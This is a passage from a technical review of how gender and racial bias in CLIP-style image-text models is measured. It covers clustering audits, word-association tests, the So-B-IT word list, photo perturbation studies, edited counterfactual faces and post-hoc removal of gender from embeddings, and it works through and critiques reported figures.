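SPEC computes the eigenvectors of $\Lambda$. An eigenvector $v$ assigns a number to each image, and the top one is the list of numbers, scaled to length 1, that makes $v^\top K_1v-v^\top K_2v$ as large as possible. Images with large numbers of the same sign are close together in the first model but not in the second. The eigenvectors at the other end of the scale show groups that only the second model forms. (*Representational Difference Explanations* (2025) pursues the same aim with a different form of clustering.)

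Applied to the two imaginary models, the method shows how easily one could misread a result about gender. Let the similarity of two photographs be 1 in the scene model if they show the same scene and 0 otherwise, and let the gender model do the same for gender. The top eigenvector then has these values, up to a common factor:

| Sports, men | Sports, women | Indoors, men | Indoors, women |
|---|---|---|---|
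| 1 | 2 | −2 | −1 |

The signs correctly separate sports from indoor scenes. But photographs of women playing sport get twice the value of those of men playing sport, because most of the sports photographs show men, and the gender model already places these close together. Jalali and colleagues display the nine images with the largest values. Here all nine would show women playing sport, and an auditor might wrongly conclude that the scene model groups images by gender, which it doesn't use at all.

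Wu, Jalali and Farnia (*KODA*, 2026) object that SPEC's groups may reflect structure that both models share. Their method finds the strongest group in one model while keeping its strength in the other below a set limit. This addresses their objection but makes the problem in the example worse, because as the limit approaches zero, women playing sport get four times the value that the men get.

In Jalali and colleagues' work with SPEC, gender comes up in a test on 10,000 artificial sentences, not in an audit of photographs. Each sentence describes a person's gender, profession and emotion, and something the person is doing with an object. RoBERTa, a text-only model, formed groups such as female firefighters and female carpenters more strongly than CLIP's text encoder, which grouped the sentences by objects such as cameras. Gender therefore shapes the groups less in CLIP's text embeddings than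 in RoBERTa's, though CLIP's may still encode gender.

The image tests compared CLIP with DINOv2, an image model trained without captions. On 70,000 face photographs, CLIP grouped children together more strongly than DINOv2 did. On pictures with words printed over them, CLIP grouped by the words and DINOv2 by the objects. This may help explain why all 29 models in the PHASE study had a cluster of watermarked pictures. With dogs, CLIP grouped by posture and DINOv2 by breed. Pose and printed text could both differ between photographs of men and women, so a gender audit with SPEC would be worthwhile.

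Such an audit would need a well-chosen second model. If two CLIP models trained on similar web data both place men close to sports fields, subtracting one model's table from the other's removes that grouping.

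## Matching faces to word lists: association tests and So-B-IT

In a cluster audit, researchers name the groups after finding them in the embeddings. An association test instead starts from a phrase they have chosen, such as "a photo of an electrician", and measures whether its embedding is closer to those of photographs of men or of women. Most of these tests use close-up portraits so that a background, such as a workshop or office, can't influence the result.

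### The score and its effect size

The simplest score is a phrase's average cosine similarity to the men's faces minus its average similarity to the women's, so a positive score means the phrase is closer to the men's faces. Suppose "a photo of an electrician" has similarities of 0.24, 0.23 and 0.22 to three men's portraits, and 0.22, 0.21 and 0.20 to three women's portraits. The averages are 0.23 and 0.21, so the score is 0.02.

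A difference of 0.02 means more when the similarities vary little from face to face. Dividing it by the standard deviation of all six similarities, about 0.013, gives an effect size of about 1.5. Apart from its sign, this is the measure $d(c)$ that Girrbach and colleagues used for words in LAION-400M's captions. The division comes from the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced in 2017 for the embeddings of single words. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to measure how readily people connect two concepts.

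The full WEAT compares two sets of targets with two sets of attributes. When Ghate and colleagues applied it to CLIP-style models, $X$ could be photographs of women, $Y$ photographs of men, $A$ pleasant words and $B$ unpleasant words. Each photograph $w$ gets a score $s(w)$, and the effect size $d$ compares the two sets of photographs:

$$s(w)=\operatorname*{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname*{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b),\qquad d=\frac{\operatorname*{mean}_{x\in X}s(x)-\operatorname*{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y)}{\operatorname*{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}s(w)}.$$

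The second set of words corrects for the fact that some faces match any sentence about a person better than others do. Hausladen and Knott found that even neutral sentences such as "a photo of a person" matched Asian women's faces best and Black men's faces worst. A test with a single phrase would count that difference as an association with whatever adjective the phrase contains. Hausladen and Knott therefore subtracted each face's similarity to the neutral sentence from its similarity to the sentence with the adjective.

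The choice of words also affects the result. When Ghate and colleagues replaced the usual words and pictures for "pleasant" and "unpleasant" with ones that people had rated for pleasantness, the variance of the effect sizes fell by 34% in the text-only tests but only 5% overall.

### Bootstrap intervals and the label-swap null

*Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias* (Konavoor, Dandekar and colleagues, 2025) applied the simple score to 220 face photographs, half of men and half of women, and to short phrases for occupations and everyday activities. It tested four models with the same architectures as OpenAI's original CLIP models.

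A bootstrap gives each score a confidence interval. A program draws 110 faces at random from the 110 men's faces, putting each one back before the next draw, and does the same for the women. It then recomputes the score. It repeats this 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. A wide interval means the score depends heavily on which people happened to be in the collection.

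The label-swap null works like shuffling gender labels in a cluster audit. The program randomly splits all 220 faces into two sets of 110 and recomputes the scores, which shows how large the scores would be by chance.

There are 20 ways to label three of the six portraits above as men. Four of them give a difference of at least 0.02 in either direction, so a result that large would turn up by chance one time in five. It is not statistically significant, despite the effect size of 1.5. The average difference over all 20 labelings, ignoring sign, is 0.009, and the real labels give about twice that.

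Konavoor and colleagues report their main result as the ratio of the average size of the scores with real labels to the average with swapped labels. For the ViT-B/32, these averages were 0.42 and 0.21, a ratio of 2.0. The other three models had ratios between 1.84 and 1.95. The paper doesn't report how often swapped labels gave an average of 0.42 or more, which is needed to judge significance.

The ratio also depends on the number of faces. Using four times as many would roughly halve the chance average, which would raise the ratio even if the model stayed the same. With 110 faces per gender, chance produces an average difference of about 0.11 standard deviations. Twice that is an effect size of about 0.2, which is small by the usual conventions and hard to reconcile with the "strong" bias in the paper's title.

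The phrases with the most extreme scores are plausible. In the ViT-B/32, "firefighter", "carpenter" and "truck driver" were closest to men, and "nurse", "teacher" and "caregiver" to women. But the category averages are not credible. They put domestic labour closer to men and technical labour closer to women, and five of the six lie outside their own confidence intervals.

As in a cluster audit, even a result far above the null would not show why the gender labels matter. Swapping labels only among people with similar hair or expressions would control for those features.

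### Audits from 2021 and 2023

Early audits of CLIP mostly counted how often it assigned particular labels. Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating CLIP*, reported OpenAI's tests of its own model, including the face and Congress tests that Radford and colleagues had described. CLIP assigned crime-related labels to 16.5% of the men's faces and 9.8% of the women's. Adding the class "child" cut the share of 10- to 19-year-olds whom CLIP placed in crime-related or non-human classes from 29.5% to 14.7%. The drop was much steeper for younger children, probably because "child" describes them better.

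For the members of Congress, the results depended on how probable a label had to be to count. At a threshold of 4%, the model applied "executive" and "military person" only to men. At 0.5%, it applied them to both genders, which may be why "suit" and "tie" then became the labels most typical of men. The lower threshold also produced "nanny" and "housekeeper" for women and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. These labels are errors, since all these people had the same job.

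An association test scores each phrase separately, so it doesn't need a threshold or a list of competing classes. But it doesn't show which label the model would assign.

Mandal, Little and Leavy (2023), in *Multimodal Bias*, combined the two approaches in an early use of WEAT on CLIP. They searched Google for "man" and "woman" in the main languages of nine world regions and used CLIP ViT-B/32 to label the 1,260 pictures they found. "Beautician" and "housekeeper" made up 43% of the occupation labels for women. They then used WEAT to compare the labels with words such as "he" and "she". The effect size for occupations is 1.47 in their table and 1.96 in their text, and either would be very large. This step compares text with text, so the photographs affect the result only through the labels CLIP chose for them.

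These audits describe models from 2021, and later models may differ even in the direction of their associations. Among the models Ghate and colleagues tested, those that did better on standard image tasks tended to associate pleasant words less with women and more with men (a correlation of −0.51 for photographs compared with words).

### So-B-IT: 374 words and four models

In *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (2024), Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues built a much broader test. Their Social Bias Implications Taxonomy, or So-B-IT, has 374 words in ten categories, including appearance, behaviour, crime, religion and occupation. They drew on earlier word lists and asked GPT-3.5 for more words, keeping about 40% of its suggestions. They put each word into a sentence such as "a photo of an ambitious person" and compared the sentence with the FairFace portraits, which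 are balanced across two genders and seven racial groups. Crowdworkers supplied the gender and race labels.

For each word, the researchers computed the effect size of each group against everyone else. They also retrieved the 100 closest portraits for each word and measured how evenly these were spread over $n$ groups. If $p_g$ is the share of group $g$, the normalised entropy is

$$H=-\frac{1}{\ln n}\sum_g p_g\ln p_g.$$

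The measure is 1 when the portraits are split evenly across groups and 0 when they all come from one group. For two genders, an 80 to 20 split gives 0.72, but a 64 to 36 split still gives 0.94, so the measure responds weakly to moderate imbalances.

Retrieval magnifies differences between men and women because it selects only the top 100 portraits, about one in a thousand. If the similarities for men and women follow two bell curves half a standard deviation apart, the curves mostly overlap, but about 85 of the top 100 portraits will come from the gender with the higher average.

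The four models date from 2021 and 2022:

| Model | Architecture | Training | Gender bias | Racial bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | ViT-B/32 | Private web data | In between | In between |
| OpenCLIP | ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | Highest | Lowest |
| FaceCLIP | ViT-B/16 | Face images from LAION-400M | In between | In between |
| DebiasCLIP | ViT-B/16 | CLIP, then debiased for gender | Lowest | Highest |

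Occupation was by far the most gendered category. In OpenCLIP, the words associated with men included "terrorist" (an effect size of 0.75), "rich" (0.62) and "ambitious" (0.53), while "sassy" (0.71) and "bossy" (0.60) were associated with women. No crime word was noticeably associated with women. The closest, "abnormal", had an effect size of just 0.02.

Some of the words refer to gender by definition, including the occupations with the strongest leanings in OpenCLIP, "delivery man" for men and "princess" for women. A model that matches "princess" to women has simply learned what the word means. Such words make a category look more biased, and they may explain part of occupations' lead over other categories.

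More than half of the 100 portraits that OpenCLIP matched to "homemaker" showed Indian women, who make up about one in 14 of the people in a collection balanced by gender and race. The matches for "farmer" were mainly Indian men, and those for "CEO" mainly White men. An analysis by gender alone would have shown only that "homemaker" is associated with women. Ghate and colleagues also found a pattern specific to one combination of race and gender, with Black women having the strongest association with unpleasant words of the groups they tested.

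Hamidieh and colleagues don't explain the result for "homemaker". The word may be especially common in captions from India, or the model may respond to jewellery or clothing at the edge of the portraits. Repeating the search with "housewife" would test the first explanation, and covering everything but the face would test the second.

### Checking the captions

To look for the source of the gender associations, Hamidieh and colleagues searched LAION-400M for captions that contained an occupation and a gendered pronoun. Female pronouns appeared in 72% of these captions for "maid", 69% for "nurse" and 66% for "housekeeper", but 33% for "farmer" and 26% for "CEO".

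The directions fit the stereotypes, but this is only weak evidence of a cause. The check covers seven words, which the researchers picked because the model had shown stereotypes for them. The OpenCLIP model they audited was trained on LAION-2B, not LAION-400M. The pronoun in a caption about a nurse may also refer to a patient.

Girrbach and colleagues avoided the pronoun problem by labelling the people in the pictures. Their counts predicted CLIP's associations less well for So-B-IT's words than for a list of social roles. They suggest this is because So-B-IT includes many adjectives, which often describe things other than people.

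### Less gender bias, more racial bias

DebiasCLIP had the least gender bias of the four models but the most racial bias. In OpenAI's CLIP, "ambitious" and "rich" were closest to East Asian people. DebiasCLIP had a smaller gap between men and women for these words, mainly among White people, but it associated both words more strongly with White people overall. For "terrorist", its gap between Middle Eastern men and women was wider than in OpenAI's CLIP. Hamidieh and colleagues suggest that when one shortcut is removed, a model relies more on others.

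However, the comparison was between a debiased ViT-B/16 and an ordinary ViT-B/32. CLIP models of different sizes can differ considerably in bias, so some of the racial bias may have existed before the debiasing. Testing the original ViT-B/16 would show how much. The results show that a model can have both low gender bias and high racial bias, but not that debiasing caused the combination.

### What a face-only image still contains

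Cropping the images to faces rules out settings such as hospital wards and sports fields as explanations for the associations, but hair, makeup, expression and lighting still vary, and any of them may differ by gender. These differences could contribute to the associations, although Hamidieh and colleagues argue that because each image shows only a face, the associations should be "exclusively explained by the biases inherent to the model itself".

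Suppose 70% of the women in a set of portraits are smiling but only 40% of the men, and a smile raises the similarity to "a photo of a friendly person" by 0.02 for everyone. The women's average similarity will be 0.006 higher, even if gender itself has no effect on the score. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.02, the effect size is 0.3. In a collection as large as FairFace, a label-swap test would show that a difference this large is very unlikely to arise by chance.

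In Hausladen and Knott's experiment with 18,000 artificial faces, smiling changed how well a face matched words for social traits more than age did. These matches also differed more between two people of the same race and gender than between two versions of one person that differed only in race or gender.

A broader smile weakened the match between men's faces and a set of negative words that includes dishonesty, but strengthened it for Asian and Black women's faces. An auditor therefore can't correct for smiling by subtracting the same amount from every smiling face's score.

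Uncontrolled features can also hide associations. Scores for the artificial faces fell into fairly distinct groups by race and gender, but the groups overlapped much more for the real photographs in FairFace and UTKFace. Hausladen and Knott attribute this to expression, lighting and pose, which vary freely in those photographs. Part of the difference may also arise because the artificial faces for all six combinations of race and gender were made from the same 100 starting faces, which removes much of the ordinary variation between groups.

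The experiment covered one CLIP model and did not vary hair or makeup separately from gender. It is still enough to show that a So-B-IT score depends on both the model and the photographs, so a different set of portraits could change it.

### Firefighters and nurses without pictures

One way to exclude hair and lighting altogether is to leave out the images. Kuchlous, Li and Wang (2024), in *Bias Begets Bias*, compared CLIP's text embedding of an occupation with the embeddings of the same word preceded by "male" or "female". These are seven of their 12 occupations:

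| Occupation | Similarity to "male" version | Similarity to "female" version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 0.971 | 0.919 | 0.052 |
| Architect | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.033 |
| Doctor | 0.962 | 0.947 | 0.015 |
| Teacher | 0.962 | 0.947 | 0.015 |
| Librarian | 0.962 | 0.951 | 0.011 |
| Receptionist | 0.954 | 0.962 | −0.008 |
| Nurse | 0.951 | 0.973 | −0.022 |

The order of the occupations largely follows familiar stereotypes, but a difference of zero may not mean that an occupation is gender-neutral. Nine of the 12 occupations are closer to their male version, including "teacher" and "librarian", and the average difference is 0.018. Adding "female" may change a phrase more than adding "male" does, whatever the occupation. Relative to that average, "doctor" leans very slightly towards women. The gap between "firefighter" and "nurse" is safer evidence, because a general effect of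 the two added words would cancel out.

Kuchlous and colleagues then returned to images, comparing the words "doctor" and "nurse" with photographs of male and female doctors and nurses from Google Images. For "doctor", the men's photographs scored 0.020 higher than the women's. For "nurse", the women's scored 0.061 higher. Because they used the same photographs for both words, a general difference in picture quality can't explain the result. Clothing could still contribute, for example if more of the men wore white coats.

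These differences matter in practice because developers use CLIP similarity to grade image generators. A generator that draws only female nurses gets a higher grade than one that draws both men and women. Kuchlous and colleagues propose comparing each picture with "male nurse" and "female nurse" and keeping the higher score. With this change, the grades for "doctor" and "nurse" stayed roughly constant as the share of men in the pictures varied.

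## Changing backgrounds and objects to test gender bias scores

Association tests use close-up portraits to exclude the surroundings. Hirota and colleagues instead used whole photographs and altered the surroundings to find out how much a gender bias score depends on them. They conclude that the dependence is strong enough to make the scores unreliable.

The study used four collections of real photographs with gender labels: COCO-gender, FACET, MIAP and PHASE. After images with several people were removed, the collections ranged from 4,724 images (COCO-gender) to 28,785 (FACET). The study drew equal numbers of men and women from these images.

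### Guessing gender from one feature

The researchers first trained classifiers to guess gender from a single feature, following Meister and colleagues' method. The colour classifier received the image shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, and the lighting classifier received a similarly coarse map of the light. The object classifier received a list of what a detection program had found, and the background classifier received the photograph with the person blacked out. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

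| Correct guesses from | COCO-gender | FACET | MIAP | PHASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 76.3% | 70.6% | 73.3% | 81.3% |
| Background | 60.9% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 66.3% |
| Colour | 56.3% | 57.0% | 57.5% | 68.0% |
| Lighting | 51.0% | 49.9% | 51.7% | 60.1% |

Lighting is useless for guessing gender except in PHASE, where every feature works best.

The object list does much better than the background, which is odd because a photograph with the person blacked out still shows most of the objects. A list may be easier to learn from than a few thousand pictures. But the list can also include things people wear or carry, such as ties and handbags, which the blackout hides. In that case, part of the "object" cue is gender presentation.

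### Altering the photographs

The researchers then altered one feature at a time, at three strengths. They shifted the hue or the brightness by up to 10, 20 or 30 steps on a 255-step scale, blacked out a random 10%, 20% or 30% of the objects, or blurred everything except the person. In a check with 200 strongly altered images, people's answers matched the original gender labels at least 99.5% of the time.

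They tested three sizes of CLIP, a SigLIP model and a CoCa model. The queries contained 85 adjectives and 97 occupations, as in "a photo of an unkind person". If $M$ is a model's MaxSkew@1000 on the original photographs and $M'$ its score on the altered ones, the relative change is

$$\Delta=100\times\left|\frac{M-M'}{M}\right|.$$

These are the scores for ViT-B/32, with the reported relative change in brackets:

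| | Original | 10% of objects masked | Weak blur | Strong blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-gender | 0.126 | 0.112 (11.6%) | 0.142 (14.3%) | 0.142 (13.3%) |
| FACET | 0.160 | 0.127 (21.9%) | 0.172 (9.9%) | 0.168 (6.8%) |
| MIAP | 0.204 | 0.171 (18.2%) | 0.213 (4.7%) | 0.216 (6.1%) |
| PHASE | 0.180 | 0.158 (14.7%) | 0.250 (43.1%) | 0.263 (51.0%) |

Each score is an average over five random samples with equal numbers of men and women.

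The largest changes, which came from blurring on PHASE, look smaller when expressed as search results. A score of 0.180 corresponds to about 60% of the top 1,000 photographs showing the same gender. That share rises to about 64% for the weak-blur score of 0.250 and about 65% for the strong-blur score of 0.263.

Hue shifts changed the scores by less than 8%. The paper reports that lighting changed them by less than 2%, but on PHASE the change reached 13.4% for ViT-L/14. This exception supports the researchers' argument, because PHASE is the only dataset where lighting helps to predict gender.

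The reported percentage changes don't quite match the changes in the average scores. A rise from 0.180 to 0.250 is 38%, not 43%, and for CoCa on PHASE the average score rose by less than 5% under weak blur, but the reported change is 29.8%. Presumably the researchers computed the changes for separate samples or groups of queries and then averaged them. Because the formula drops the sign, increases and decreases add up instead of cancelling. This would explain how a strong hue shift could leave ViT-B/32's average score on PHASE at 0.180 and still count as a 7.4% change. Noise can't explain all the reported changes, though, because slight brightness shifts changed the scores by less than 1.5% on the other three collections.

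### Cue strength and model rankings

Across the CLIP-style models, the correlation was 0.54 between how well a feature predicts gender and how much altering it changes the bias score. Hirota and colleagues take this as support for their account, but a black patch over an object is a stronger alteration than a small hue shift. Objects could rank highest on both measures just because blacking them out is a drastic change.

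Comparing the same alteration across collections avoids this problem, but the results are mixed. Objects predict gender least well in FACET, yet masking 10% of them changed the scores most there. The average change over the five models was 16% on FACET, 14% on PHASE and about 11% on the other two collections. The results for weak blur fit the account better. Blurring changed the scores by 26% on average on PHASE, where the background is most informative, and by 9% to 13% on the other collections.

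For six chatbot-style models, the correlation was only 0.31. These models answered questions such as "Is the person in this image selfish?", and the score was the difference between men and women in the share of "yes" answers. Weak blur changed mPLUG-Owl3's score on COCO-gender by 175%, the most striking figure in the abstract, as the gap grew from 0.9 to 2.5 percentage points. Even a small change looks large in relative terms when the starting value is this small, although the researchers excluded gaps below half a point. This is less of a concern for the CLIP-style models, whose original scores all lie between 0.126 and 0.245. ViT-B/32's jump on PHASE is also the largest in absolute terms.

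The paper also says that the alterations "drastically alter model rankings". Its example for CLIP-style models, blurring on COCO-gender, is a weak one, because only models with adjacent ranks swap positions and SigLIP has the highest score throughout. PHASE is a better example. By average score, ViT-B/32 is the least biased of the five models on the original photographs and the most biased after weak blurring, which matters to anyone choosing a model by its PHASE score.

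### Masking lowers the scores and blurring raises them

The direction of the effects follows a clear pattern that the relative change does not show. Five models, four collections and three strengths give 60 comparisons for each alteration. Masking objects lowered the average score in 59 of them, and blurring the background raised it in 59.

The drop under masking is consistent with objects contributing to the gender imbalance. The rise under blurring is harder to explain if backgrounds inflate the scores, because removing background detail should then lower them.

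A likely explanation is that blurring the background gives the person more weight in the embedding. *Image Segmentation Using Text and Image Prompts* (2021) found that blurring or darkening the background improved CLIP's match between a picture and the name of the object in the foreground. *Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge* (2024) combines blur with a red circle and a greyscale background to make the embedding represent one region of the image.

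Blurring backgrounds can raise a bias score even if the backgrounds have nothing to do with gender. Suppose a model rates men's photographs as 0.01 more similar to "a photo of a doctor" than women's on average, and the similarities within each gender follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.04. In a balanced collection the size of PHASE (8,062 images), about 60% of the top 1,000 will show men. If blurring removes enough irrelevant variation to cut the standard deviation to 0.028, the share rises to 64%. This increase is as large as the change for ViT-B/32 under weak blur.

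Hirota and colleagues leave this possibility out of their theoretical argument. They treat the probability of an output $o$ for gender $g$ as an average over contexts. For a finite list of contexts $c$, it is

$$P(o\mid g)=\sum_{c} w_g(c)\,P(o\mid g,c),$$

where $w_g(c)$ is the share of gender $g$'s photographs that have context $c$. If men and women appear in each context equally often, these shares are the same for both, and the result stays the same as long as the alteration preserves the overall distribution of contexts. Random hue shifts may come close to meeting that condition. Blurring every background doesn't, so a large change under blur is not evidence of a link between background and gender.

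The edits may also affect photographs of men and women unequally. In COCO, women take up more of the picture than men, so blurring the background changes more of a typical photograph of a man.

In ten of the 20 combinations of model and collection, strong blur changed the score less than weak blur did. For ViT-H/14 on MIAP, weak blur raised the average score from 0.200 to 0.226, while strong blur lowered it to 0.194. If the change in score measured how much a model relies on the background, strong blur should have had the larger effect. The weak setting may already remove most of the useful detail, and the rest of the variation may come from how the models handle unnatural images.

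The black patches used to mask objects are also unnatural. For ViT-B/32 on FACET, masking 10% of the objects changed the score by 21.9%, and masking 30% changed it by only 24.2%, so the presence of patches may matter more than which objects they hide. Placing patches of the same size where there are no objects would test this. Masking only objects that are equally common in photographs of men and women would show whether the objects' link to gender matters.

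### Wrong scores, or bias that runs through context?

Whether the scores are wrong depends on what they are supposed to measure. Context distorts a test of whether a model treats a man and a woman differently in otherwise identical pictures. But the original score correctly measures whether a search for doctors returns mostly men in the collection at hand, even if context causes the imbalance. Hirota and colleagues decided against cropping the photographs to the person because models are ordinarily used on whole scenes. By that reasoning, an imbalance that comes from offices and sports fields is part of the model's behaviour, though it may not carry over to a collection with different scenes.

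Smith, Farinha and colleagues (2023) showed in *Balancing the Picture* that context alone can produce practically the same gender bias score as CLIP. They took COCO photographs with equal numbers of men and women, replaced the gendered words in the captions with neutral ones, and ranked the captions with a simple program that counts shared words and gives rare words more weight. The program had no information about gender, but its MaxSkew@25 was 0.25, compared with 0.24 for CLIP. A random ranking scored 0.14, because 25 photographs rarely split evenly.

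Smith and colleagues then used an image editor to produce a male and a female version of the person in each of 3,973 photographs, leaving the rest of the scene unchanged. CLIP's MaxSkew@25 was 0.26 on a balanced set of the originals and 0.23 on the edited pairs. They conclude that measured gender bias comes largely from associations with the scene rather than from gender itself.

Their results suggest the opposite. The gap between CLIP's score and the random ranking's 0.14 fell from 0.12 to 0.09, so about three quarters of it remained. A model that ranked the edited pictures by background alone would place the two versions of each photograph side by side and score close to zero, so CLIP must have responded to the edited people. The edits may have exaggerated gender differences, since the researchers used CLIP to select versions that clearly resembled the intended gender. CLIP also recognised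 gender slightly more often in the edited pictures (95.5%) than in the originals (93.6%).

The word-counting program shows that context alone can produce a score like CLIP's, and the edited pairs suggest that the person alone can too. The perturbation study gives good evidence that the scores depend on context, but it can't measure how much of a score comes from context and how much from the person.

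### Adding instability to the score

Hirota and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a benchmark free of incidental cues, because nobody can label and balance them all. They recommend publishing each bias score together with its average relative change under such alterations. They also suggest combining the two:

$$\beta=\text{bias}\times(1+\alpha\Delta),$$

where $\Delta$ is now a fraction and $\alpha$ sets how heavily instability counts. They give the example of a model with a bias of 0.05 and a change of 10%, which they consider "more reliably unbiased" than one with a bias of 0.03 and a change of 50%. The table adds two real models, with $\Delta$ averaged over the four weak alterations:

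| | Bias | Δ | β, α = 1 | β, α = 2 | β, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable example | 0.050 | 10% | 0.055 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Unstable example | 0.030 | 50% | 0.045 | 0.060 | 0.075 |
| ViT-H/14 on PHASE | 0.205 | 7.7% | 0.221 | 0.237 | 0.252 |
| ViT-B/32 on PHASE | 0.180 | 15.0% | 0.207 | 0.234 | 0.261 |

The stable example ranks ahead only if $\alpha$ is above 2, and ViT-H/14 only if $\alpha$ is above about 2.2. Both rankings depend on $\alpha$, and the data give no basis for choosing its value.

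Multiplying the bias by its relative change gives the absolute change, so the composite score $\beta$ equals $M+\alpha\,|M-M'|$, and a small starting score no longer inflates the result. But $\beta$ ignores the direction of the change. If removing objects halves one model's score and raises another's by half, both models get the same penalty, although the first result suggests that the objects were adding to the imbalance and the second that they were masking it. Publishing the signed change for each alteration would be more informative than any single number.

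### Faces that differ in one attribute

Another approach is to build test pictures in which only one thing varies. Hausladen and Knott did this with 18,000 artificial faces, the most thorough example for CLIP. They found that smiling and lighting both affected CLIP's social judgements, so they warn that an audit that doesn't control for such features can reach the wrong conclusion about bias.

The effect of lighting doesn't necessarily contradict the perturbation study, where brightness hardly mattered. Hausladen and Knott found that lighting moved the matches with positive and negative words up and down together (a correlation of 0.93), making faces easier or harder to match with any description. That needn't change the balance between men and women, as long as both appear in similar light. The artificial faces also varied in the direction of a strong light source, which is a bigger change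 than a small brightness shift.

Controlled face images can also reveal patterns that are hard to see in ordinary photographs. In the bias that Hausladen and Knott call most striking, Black women's faces matched words for competence worst of all six combinations of race and gender when smiling least, and best when smiling most. Black women's faces matched words for warmth least well in middle age, whereas White women's matched them best at that age. These age patterns were not clear in the ordinary photographs of FairFace and UTKFace.

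Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023) created the faces for *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*. Their generator turns a list of numbers into a face. They produced 100,000 faces, used an existing classifier to label each face's gender, and found the direction in the space of those lists that best separated the two labels. Moving a starting face along this direction makes it look more male or more female. They did this for 100 starting faces, each in three racial groups, and collected nine human ratings of each picture's apparent gender, skin tone, age, expression and realism. The ratings agreed well with the intended changes.

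This method has the same weakness as the "bearded" direction in CLIP's embeddings. If the generated women have longer hair or smile more often than the generated men, the gender direction will include hair and smiles. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that an edit can change attributes besides the intended one. Hausladen and Knott also found small differences in brightness between the groups. The experiment therefore isolates expression and lighting better than it isolates gender.

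### Biases of the image generators

Hirota and colleagues chose blur and black patches because image generators add their own stereotypes. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (Seo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence for this concern. The researchers gave three editing models 84 portraits and 20 instructions, such as to show the person as a doctor. None of the instructions mentioned skin colour, race or gender, but automated judges found lighter skin in 62–71% of the results. The rate was 72–75% for Indian and Black people and 44% for White people. Human raters confirmed the racial difference but saw much less lightening overall. In a separate test with 50 occupations, two of the editors shifted people's apparent gender towards the stereotype in 84% and 86% of cases.

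An auditor who used an image editor to turn a male nurse into a female one might also change the nurse's skin, clothes or expression, and then count the effect of those changes as gender bias.

Other results are more reassuring. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026) found that editing models made more unrequested changes to men's faces, especially dark-skinned men's, but were no better at following instructions that fit a gender stereotype. *VIGNETTE* (2025), a bias test for chatbot-style models, repeated part of its evaluation with pictures from a second generator and found broadly similar patterns. The patterns are therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of one generator, though two generators can share a bias if they learned from similar web pictures.

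One compromise is to edit as little of a real photograph as possible. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed only the faces in 48 photographs of people at work, producing ten combinations of race and gender for each. They kept clothes, pose and background the same, but adjusted hair slightly where the new face would otherwise have looked implausible. They tested chatbot-style models, not CLIP. When the models had to say which of two people earned more, they tended to choose the male version.

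Chen and colleagues also compared one model's answers on the edited pictures with its answers on ordinary photographs, measuring how far each gender's answers departed from the overall pattern. For questions about salary, the measure was 4.2 for women and 4.7 for men on the edited pictures, against 7.5 and 11.7 on the ordinary ones. The two sets show different people and jobs, so the drop only roughly indicates how much context contributes. Keeping the clothes fixed is also a limitation, because a woman's face above a man's suit and haircut may be a weaker signal of gender than any real photograph of a woman.

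## Deleting gender from finished embeddings and testing what remains

Researchers can also try to remove gender from the embeddings instead of controlling the test pictures. Post-hoc debiasing edits a finished model's embeddings without retraining the model, and searches and classifications then use the edited versions. The approach comes from research on word embeddings, where Gonen and Goldberg (2019) found in *Lipstick on a Pig* that most of the gendered grouping remained after the edit.

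### Word embeddings without a gender direction

A word embedding represents a word as a vector learned from the text around it. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed measuring a word's gender bias as its component along a gender direction. They computed this direction from the differences between ten pairs of gendered words, such as "he" and "she". If $g$ is a vector of length 1 in that direction, projection replaces each embedding $x$ with

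$$x'=x-(x\cdot g)\,g.$$

The method leaves words such as "mother" unchanged because they refer to gender by definition. It removes the component along $g$ from every other word's vector, so their bias by this measure is zero.

Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words that leaned most towards men before the edit and the 500 that leaned most towards women. They used k-means to sort the words' edited embeddings into two clusters. The clusters matched the words' original leanings with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% for the unedited embeddings. They also tested a method that trains word embeddings to store gender in the last coordinate, which users can then drop. Clusters of those embeddings still matched with 85.6% accuracy.

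These 1,000 words have the strongest gender leanings in the vocabulary, so the clustering result is weak evidence about words that lean only mildly. In a second test that covered more of those words, Gonen and Goldberg computed the share of each word's nearest neighbours that had originally leaned towards men. The correlation between this share and the word's original bias was 0.74 before projection and 0.69 after.

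The neighbours stay because the gender direction contributes little to most similarities. For two words $x$ and $y$,

$$x\cdot y=(x\cdot g)(y\cdot g)+x'\cdot y'.$$

Suppose "nurse" and "receptionist" have a cosine similarity of 0.50, and each has a component of 0.2 towards women along the gender direction. That direction then accounts for only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of the similarity. Removing it and rescaling both vectors to length 1 gives a similarity of 0.46/0.96, or 0.48. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

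### Dropping the most informative coordinates

Wang, Liu and Wang (2021), in *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?*, edited CLIP embeddings to make image search more balanced. Their queries were COCO captions without the gendered words, such as "A person with a red helmet on a small moped on a dirt road." For each query, they counted the images of men in the top ten, subtracted the number of images of women, and divided by the total of the two.

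In a collection of 1,000 images, CLIP's average score was 0.265. The paper reports this as 6.4 images of men for every 3.6 of women, although its formula gives 6.3 and 3.7. The score doesn't account for how many men and women are in the collection. Men outnumber women in COCO, so a search that ignored gender might also return more men.

The editing method has three steps:

1. Estimate the mutual information between each coordinate of the image embeddings and the gender label, meaning how much the coordinate's value reduces uncertainty about the label.
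2. Drop the 100 coordinates with the highest mutual information from all image and text embeddings.
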